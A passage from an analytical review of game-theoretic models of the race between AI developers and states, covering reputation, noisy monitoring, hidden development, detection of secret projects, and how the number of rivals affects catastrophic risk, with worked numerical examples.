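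Replacement can even make the effects of reputation permanent, because it prevents rivals from ever becoming certain that the developer is ordinary. According to Mailath and Samuelson's survey, Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson (2012) showed that this happens if replacement is rare and the player is patient enough. Yet the prospect of replacement also makes a leader less patient. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), voters decide whether to keep a politician, so how much the politician values the future depends on the chance of staying in office. Suppose a chief executive has a discount factor of 0.9, cares only about rounds in office and has an 80% chance of surviving each one. The effective discount factor is then 0.72. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the largest loss the executive would accept to retaliate once falls from the value of deterring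 9 challenges to the value of deterring about 2.6, even if retaliation were certain to stop every rival.

### Short records and ratings

A reputation can also last because rivals do not know the whole record. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu 2011) studies customers who must pay to look into a firm's past. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its bad conduct lies further back than any customer will look, then exploits its customers and starts again. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz 2011), newcomers see only the last few periods. Suppose newcomers see only a developer's last three opportunities to retaliate. The developer could retaliate against three breaches, ignore the fourth and retaliate against the next three. Newcomers who saw the lapse would know that the developer does not always retaliate, but later ones would not.

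A developer that can delete its failures is worse off than one whose rivals forget them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) models a firm that can easily erase parts of its record. An honest firm should have a long record, so customers distrust any firm with a short one, and reputations grow slowly. If the firm expects to stay in business long enough, it still has a reason to build a reputation but gains almost nothing from it. Developers that settle their disputes in secret may have a similar problem, since rivals cannot tell whether a developer with a clean record answered every breach.

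A trusted intermediary may be able to preserve a reputation by limiting what others see. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems*, considers an agency that observes all the noisy signals about a seller but publishes only the seller's current rating, chosen from a finite list. Buyers cannot reconstruct the history, so they never learn the seller's type. The seller keeps putting in effort because a bad enough run of signals would lead to a low rating and a period of punishment. An outside body could similarly rate how reliably AI developers respond to breaches, but it would need to see the evidence and keep most of it confidential.

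### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Noise weakens a reputation by hiding retaliation, but it also leads players to punish rivals that have done nothing wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again. If this punishment is severe enough, nobody cheats, and every price war results from weak demand. The firms understand this but must fight anyway, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, each of them could overproduce safely.

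The same reasoning applies to the race with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and that cutting corners sets off an alarm 90% of the time. False alarms also occur when both developers are holding back. After any alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds and then resume restraint. The shortest punishment that deters them depends on how common false alarms are:

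| Chance of a false alarm per round | Rounds of racing needed | Share of rounds spent racing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 5 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 40% | No length is enough | 100% | 1.0 |

In the rows where deterrence works, the developers cut corners only as punishment, but with 30% false alarms they still spend most of their time racing. Under the grim trigger, the first false alarm would start a permanent race. If false alarms occur 10% of the time, this would happen after ten rounds on average.

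These payoffs leave out the danger of racing. Suppose racing has a hazard rate (the chance of disaster per round, given that none has happened yet) of 1%. Over 40 rounds with 30% false alarms, the developers would race for about 24 rounds and face about a 21% risk of disaster, even if neither cheated.

The standard remedy for noise is to punish harshly but only on strong evidence. This makes the problem worse for developers that punish by racing, because a harsher punishment means a longer or more reckless race. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1986) found that the best cartels generally punish this way, because milder punishments have to follow weaker evidence and so hit the innocent more often. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation.

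A developer that waits for strong evidence also retaliates less often, which weakens its reputation whenever its rivals had expected retaliation. It may also be the only developer with the evidence. The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they know when a punishment has begun and when it will end. If a developer acts on private intelligence, a rival that has kept to the standard will see only that the developer has started to race, and may retaliate.

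## Models of the AI race when rivals can see each other

If two developers can see each other's speed exactly and without delay, neither punishes the other by mistake, and neither can profit from a head start before the other responds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race of this kind and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

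### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means that both firms stay at the threshold as it rises, advancing at speed g.

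A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. They discount future profits at rate r. Suppose that they are level at the threshold and that the hazard rate beyond it is a constant λ. For each unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

pacing for ever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

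racing for ever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Profits grow faster in a race, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate. Pacing is worth more than racing if λ exceeds the first cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same comparison applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount.

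The second cutoff applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. A firm gives up more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival, because a rival that also slows does less damage to the firm's profits.

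With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

| Hazard rate | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

The last column covers two simple strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. In the first, a firm always races. In the second, firms pace along the threshold when they are level, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and a leader either waits for it or keeps going, whichever gives the leader the higher payoff.

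At a hazard of 0.3, the race is a Deadlock. Either firm can secure a payoff of at least 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so the threat of a race does not deter either firm. At 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but both may still race. The range of hazards in which this can happen is (1 − g)β wide, so it would disappear if the firms did not take profits from each other.

Firms that care only about profit may tolerate a high risk of disaster before they prefer pacing. Suppose racing adds 50 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth and safety research moves at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5). The first cutoff is then a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, or about a 22% chance of disaster in the first year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to others. Faster safety research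 also makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard rate of 0.9 is then enough to rule out the strategy of always racing.

### A threat that needs no reputation for toughness

Fudenberg and Koh also show that the grim trigger can sustain pacing. A defector gains no head start, because its rival responds at once. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that defects gets 0.345 instead of 0.40. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players had to be patient enough to forgo the gain from one round of defection. Here, the discount rate does not appear in either cutoff if the hazard is constant.

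The result holds provided the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, however far the firms run ahead of safety. A firm facing a rival that always races then does best by racing too, so it would carry out the threat. Mutual racing is then also the worst outcome either firm can suffer in any equilibrium, so no harsher threat would be credible. Pacing can therefore last if and only if, at every stage, both firms value it at least as much as mutual racing.

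Unlike the chain store's threat of a price war, this one is therefore believable even from a developer that nobody suspects of being tough.

Reputation can still affect which equilibrium the firms reach. In one example, a firm at the safety threshold has a small lead of 0.1, again with a hazard of 0.9. If it slows to speed g, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader, while slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will join it. Even a weak reputation for restraint would let the rival get the leader to slow down, unless everyone expects the rival to race.

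With these numbers, a firm that is more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by waiting, even if it knows that its rival would pace once it caught up. A reputation for conditional restraint is therefore most useful between developers that are close together in the race.

Cooperation between the firms may not be safe either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, there are equilibria in which they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would from pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it will get its own. By keeping this agreement, the firms would expose everyone else to the danger.

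### Stopping for good

Slowing down in this model is reversible, so if the leader waits, its rival may catch up and then keep racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms can only stop permanently, and that the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival has stopped. If each firm would immediately see the other stop, and both know that the other is rational, they cannot race forever, because one can stop first, confident that the other will follow. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it.

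Such firms may still stop very late. The race lasts at least until a monopolist would stop, and at most until a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would stand still. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows continuously at a rate of 0.4. With a moderate contest for market share, the race ends after between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time, when the cumulative chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%.

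Both models assume that the firms see everything immediately. Pacing is harder to sustain if new AI models stay hidden until their release. A firm that suspects its rival would never stop may also race forever.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race at all. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

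first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the player prefers to be first whenever πV exceeds I. But deployment has a positive expected value only if πV also exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss.

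For example, let π = 0.5, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 200. The first to deploy expects −60 and the second −100, so each developer would rather be first. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, but being first is still better by 40.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. Tan is explicit about this: the race is already under way, and the rival's acceleration is the default. Suppose instead that both players get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, a player that trusts its rival to wait also prefers to wait, since 0 is better than −60. The players are then in an assurance game, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. A player deploys only if the chance that its rival will deploy anyway is greater than

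1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Wait, and rival deploys | Neither deploys | Chance of rival deploying above which it pays to go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 0 | 60% |
| 400 | −160 | −200 | 0 | 80% |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 0 | 92% |

The larger the catastrophe, the less a player needs to trust its rival to wait itself. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, an 8% chance that the rival will also wait is enough. Tan's result is therefore the extreme case in which that chance is zero.

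The same cancellation occurs in a narrower form in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If a firm is level with a rival that will race regardless, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival still advances the frontier. This is one reason racing remains an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. But firms in this model can also make their own speed depend on their rival's, which Tan's players cannot do once one of them has deployed.

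A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to go first. If the rival's system has only a 0.4 probability of being safe, a player that waits expects −120 instead of −100 when D is 200. It now deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to go ahead, rather than 60%. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They cannot all be right that they are the safest, so the premium may push several developers to deploy at the same time.

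### No second strike

Tan's argument about retaliation is harder to answer. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first can expect a second strike. A developer that deploys AGI first need not fear retaliation, because a safe system makes it too dominant for the loser to hurt, and an unsafe one causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone before rivals can retaliate.

This matters most late in the race. Suppose V stays at 100, I at 10 and D at 200, while continued safety research gradually raises π. As long as the chance of catastrophe is above 30%, a player expects to lose by deploying, and it will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Below 30%, the player gains by deploying first even if its rival would have waited. But deployment isn't worthwhile for the two players together until the chance falls below 18%, because each would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Between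 18% and 30%, trust alone no longer restrains them, and retaliation after deployment comes too late.

Tan therefore expects monitoring to have opposite effects on safety at different stages of the race. A developer that sees its rival is far from deployment has time to do more safety work. Near the end, a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first.

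How far this undermines deterrence depends on whether a single move can decide the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress is gradual, and a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up, so its rival always has something left to lose. Tan instead assumes one irreversible deployment, after which the loser gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right about the winner's gains, developers can still punish a rival that gets ahead.

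### When one defection might win the race

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a chance of outright victory weakens retaliation. Take the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. Holding back for ever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Now let a defector have a chance w of winning the race at once, which brings a prize of 100 and ends the game. If it does not win, its rival races for ever from the next round, which leaves the defector with a further 9. Defection is then worth

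5 + 100w + 9(1 − w).

This exceeds 30 when w is above 16/91, or about 18%. Without the prize, defection would yield only 14, and the grim trigger would easily deter it.

| Prize for winning outright | Chance of winning at once above which defection pays |
|---|---|
| 25 | Never pays |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |

A reputation for harsher retaliation helps surprisingly little. Even if the rival could permanently reduce a failed defector's payoff to zero, with a prize of 100 the defector would still need only a 25% chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. Retaliation matters only if the defection fails, so it deters less as success becomes more likely.

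Patience has a larger effect. At a discount factor of 0.99, steady restraint is worth 300, so a developer would not defect even for a certain prize of 100. At 0.8, a 6% chance of that prize is enough to tempt it. Retaliation can deter quite well early in a race, when no single breach is likely to be decisive and many profitable rounds lie ahead, but it deters least when a developer believes that its next model may decide the race.

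The alternative is to make winning less valuable. If an agreement forced the winner to give up half of the prize of 100, the threshold would rise from 18% to 39%. Tan considers a windfall clause, under which the winner shares its gains. With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 200, the loser would have to receive about 48% of those gains for players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Tan also considers requiring the developer to post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that no developer could afford that for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

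### More than two developers

When there are more developers, each has more rivals to worry about and contributes less to the shared danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This is the same cancellation that Tan describes, but here it occurs only when there are enough competitors.

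Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect by modeling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but its speed adds to a risk that all the labs share.

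| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the rest of the model around it. The direction of the effect is more informative than the levels, but even the direction depends partly on how an additional lab changes the total risk. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of risk, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

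The labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and cannot retaliate, so the model shows what a developer can achieve by being careful without threatening the others. If one of three labs slows to the pace that a rule binding all three would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring.

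Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such a commitment and expect competitors to respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five, more than fifteen times. A developer's reputation for caution could therefore make rivals speed up when there are several of them, even though it would slow a single rival.

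More rivals also make trust harder to sustain. In Tan's example with D = 200, a player waits if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that nobody else will deploy. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of deploying regardless, the chance that none does is 80% with one rival, 41% with four and 33% with five. The player therefore waits with four rivals but deploys with five, even though each rival is as trustworthy as before. Having several rivals also complicates retaliation, because a developer that responds to one defector by racing also threatens those that kept to the standard, and they may race in turn.

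### A moratorium between states

Similar conditions determine whether states would pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, and observing a moratorium. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. The result depends on C, the harm from losing control, expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

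The formulas give two thresholds for C when two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

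An uneven race can have a worse outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and C is 2. The leader has little to gain from speed and prefers to pause even if the laggard races. By racing, the laggard raises its own chance of winning from 12% to about 38%, and it considers the risk worth taking. The leader cannot deter it by threatening to race, because the laggard knows that carrying out the threat would leave the leader worse off. The leader would have to threaten something else, such as cutting off the laggard's supply of advanced chips.

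## Models of the AI race with secret development and distrust

In the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a race deters a firm because its rival sees it speed up and responds at once. Real developers usually learn later what a rival has built. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Future models may stay hidden for longer. Of the study's 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and safeguard most advanced models, especially those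 used only internally.

### A defection that stays hidden

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rival learns of a defection before the next round. Suppose instead that the defection stays hidden for k rounds. The defector then collects T in each of those rounds and P in every later one, which is worth

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Holding back for ever is still worth R / (1 − δ), so the grim trigger deters defection if

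δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor has to be at least this high:

| Rounds before the rival finds out | T = 5 | T = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The same condition gives the longest lag at which deterrence still works. Let a round last a month and T be 5. If a developer gives next month's payoff 99% of the weight of this month's, the threat deters it at lags of up to 68 months. But if it also expects a 5% chance each month that the race will end, its effective discount factor is only 0.94, and the longest lag is 11 months. A reputation for harsher retaliation allows a longer lag. If the rival would reduce the defector's payoff to 0 instead of 1, the longest lag rises from 11 months to 14.

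### Hidden models and a lasting lead

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their pacing model. Each new AI model stays inside the firm for a time L and then goes on sale. The rival sees only the models on sale, and only those earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly races advances at speed 1 while its rival advances at the safe speed g. The rival finds out after time L and races too, but it can go no faster than the first firm, which therefore keeps a lead of L(1 − g) permanently.

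Suppose that the hazard rate above the safety threshold is a constant λ, and write a for r − α + βg + λ. Defection is then worth

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × [1/a − 1/(a + β(1 − g))].

The first term, 1/a, is what the defector would get if its rival never responded. The rest is the defector's loss from the rival's response, which shrinks as the lag grows. If the hazard is high enough for both firms to prefer pacing, but not so high that a firm would refuse to punish defection by racing, pacing is an equilibrium as long as L does not exceed L*, the value at which defection and pacing are worth the same.

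Putting the numbers from the earlier example into this formula (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so that pacing is worth 0.40) gives these limits:

| Hazard rate | Defection if the rival responds at once | Defection if the rival never responds | Longest lag, L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
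| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

One unit of time is how long joint racing takes to multiply each firm's profits by about 2.7. If that takes two years, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 15 months at a hazard of 0.9, but only about two months at 0.6. At the 15-month limit, the defector's permanent lead raises its profits about 36% above what they would be if the firms were level.

Patience matters in this model, unlike in the one without a lag, because a developer profits from defecting before it is punished. Cutting the discount rate r from 3 to 1.2 roughly triples the longest lag, to 1.93 at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.30 at a hazard of 0.6.

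At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a firm gains nothing by racing while its rival paces, even if the rival never finds out. Racing alone adds (1 − g)α, or 1.0 in this example, to the firm's profit growth, but its own models then determine the level of danger. A hazard at least as large as the extra growth cancels or outweighs the gain. Neither firm then needs to threaten the other. Joint racing is still an equilibrium at every lag, so a high hazard does not guarantee that the firms will pace.

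At lower hazards, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators. The model may understate how much firms need this commitment, because it assumes that hidden AI systems cannot speed up research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can use its most capable systems internally to develop the next ones faster. A secret lead could then keep growing after the rival responded, which would make the longest tolerable lag shorter than L*.

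### How likely detection has to be

A rival may also never discover a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. A country that secretly resumes gets P if the other finds out in time to restart its own programme, and T otherwise. It therefore complies if the chance of timely detection is at least (T − R) / (T − P), the same ratio as in the grim-trigger condition. Gan's illustrative payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1, so a 32% chance is enough.

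A discovery is timely if it comes before the cheating country catches up with the other's frozen technology. In Gan's main example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because computing power keeps growing. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start and too slow a year later. To keep the chance of a timely discovery at 32%, they have to shorten the average time to a discovery from 31 months to 15 over those two years. This raises the cost of monitoring, and from month 18.9 the countries would rather race than pay it. Halving the cost delays that point to month 31.8.

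If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading AI companies are probably closer to this case.

This kind of deterrence also leaves a large risk if a country miscalculates, because a secret breakout with a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to find a breach within about five months on average, which takes about three and a half times as much monitoring as Gan's countries would pay for.

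How easily cheating can be detected depends on what the cheater has to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a country would find it difficult to hide a facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, although nobody could rule one out with full confidence. It estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 20.2 million such chips produced to their owners, which puts a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. Tracing chips is less useful between companies, because a developer can run a secret project in a known data centre.

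### When restraint stays hidden

A lag can also hide a firm's decision to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which stopping is permanent and a rival learns of it only after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses profits to its advancing rival and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. The rival then stops too if the technology is already dangerous enough.

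Fudenberg and Koh's example has a discount rate r of 0.1, a constant hazard λ of 1 while either firm is still advancing, and profits that grow at rate α = 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate β = 0.25 with its rival's. For each unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping together is worth 10. If one firm stops and its rival never does, the firm that stopped gets 0.74. Against a rival that races until it hears the news, stopping first is worthwhile only if ω is greater than

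rα / (λ − α + β).

This comes to 1/15, so a firm would stop first if the news took less than 15 units of time on average. The lag can be this long because stopping together is worth much more than racing. At the threshold, the news has only a one in sixteen chance of arriving before a disaster, yet a firm does as well by stopping first as by racing. Firms need faster news if they are less patient or if progress is more profitable, and can accept slower news if the technology is more dangerous.

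When news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. When news travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps a small lead. But if news travels fast, this lead is worth only about as much as a firm loses when both race for one more average lag, so neither firm gains by holding out for long.

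The firms in this model cannot punish each other, because a firm that has stopped can never resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could help firms stop earlier or could keep them racing for longer.

### A rival that may never stop

The outlook is worse if each firm suspects the other would keep going whatever happened. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise a commitment type that never stops. This doubt makes a firm reluctant to stop, because its rival may not follow, whereas in the chain-store game a small doubt about the incumbent helped it deter entry.

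Two rational firms could stop in either of two ways. One could stop first and hope that the other follows, or both could stop at a date that each expects the other to observe. In the second case, a firm may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With the same numbers as before, these courses are worth:

| | Average lag of 2 | Average lag of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop at once | 10 | 10 |
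| The rival stops now, and the firm waits for proof | 5.45 | 8.08 |
| The firm stops now, and a rational rival follows on hearing the news | 3.24 | 6.27 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With an average lag of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below 8.7%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium.
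- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops. Neither firm would stop first against a rival that was waiting for news.
- Above 17.4%, a firm would stop first if it expected a rational rival to wait for news. This limits how often two rational firms can race forever. If each is 50% likely to be rational, the chance is at most 4.4%.

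Faster detection can make cooperation harder, because neither firm stops if each waits for the other to go first. Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped becomes more attractive when detection is faster, since the firm that waits loses less time. Stopping first also becomes more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

Suppose each firm is about 8.3% likely to be rational. If the average lag is longer than 2.3 units, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, each firm is tempted to wait but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is shorter than 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring shortens the lag, so a modest improvement could do harm even though a large one would help.

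These trust thresholds are low mainly because the danger is extreme. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1 and an average lag of 2, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless the firms are at least 38% likely to be rational. Trust also cannot protect a rational firm from a rival that really never stops. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, three quarters of pairs contain at least one firm that is not rational, and disaster is certain in those pairs.

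A developer that wants its rivals to stop needs them to believe that it would stop too. Slowing down when a rival slows down would be better evidence of this than speeding up when the rival speeds up, provided that the rival can see the slowdown.

### When knowing a rival's position makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that secrecy can also make a race safer. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity measures how much a team minds another's success. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

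Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Companies have at least some idea of their own capability, so the last two columns are the most relevant. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. For µ = 4, publishing capabilities more than doubles the risk. But in the third row, publishing them lowers the risk, because a team that can see it is well ahead has less reason to hurry.

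The result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a two-state version of the model. The more decisive the race, the more a small advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning. In their main example, making capabilities public increases the danger only if the race is very decisive. At the threshold where openness starts to increase the danger, a state even with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by lowering its safety level by 10 percentage points. If lowering safety brings a smaller advantage than that, openness is safer, because states that see they are far apart compete less and those that are close have less to gain from taking risks.

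If an AI race becomes more decisive towards its end, publishing capabilities could help early and do harm late, as Tan expects of monitoring.

### Seeing capability and seeing conduct

These results do not show that developers should hide how they behave. The teams and states in both models choose their safety levels once, without seeing each other's choice, so they cannot punish recklessness or reward restraint. They can learn from published capabilities how close the race is, but not whether a rival has cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

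In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, everyone knows how much capability safety research can handle, so rivals can tell that a firm whose models exceed that level has broken the standard. In practice, nobody knows the level so precisely. A strong new model may come from a developer that skipped its tests or from one with better researchers, so a rival that punishes every surprising advance will sometimes punish a developer for being more skilled.

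To retaliate accurately, developers need to know what their rivals did, such as which tests they ran and whether they used a model internally before finishing those tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats much of this information as separate from a model's capability. It argues that alignment assessments, control measures and internal governance are relevant to any model that a company uses for privileged tasks, whether or not the public can also use it.

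An outside inspector could report whether a developer had finished its agreed tests without publishing the model's scores. Rivals would then know whether to retaliate without learning exactly how close the race was. Pacing is harder to check this way because it is a limit on capability. If an inspector certified that a developer had kept to the limit, rivals would also learn roughly how far they had to go to overtake it.

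## Simulated populations of developers that punish one another

The firms in the equilibrium models look ahead and work out what their rivals will do. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. It starts with a population of players who each follow a fixed strategy, play against one another, and occasionally copy a player that earns more, and it examines which strategies spread. Since 2019, the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-workers have used this method to study whether developers that respond to corner-cutting can compete successfully with developers that cut corners.

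### The race game

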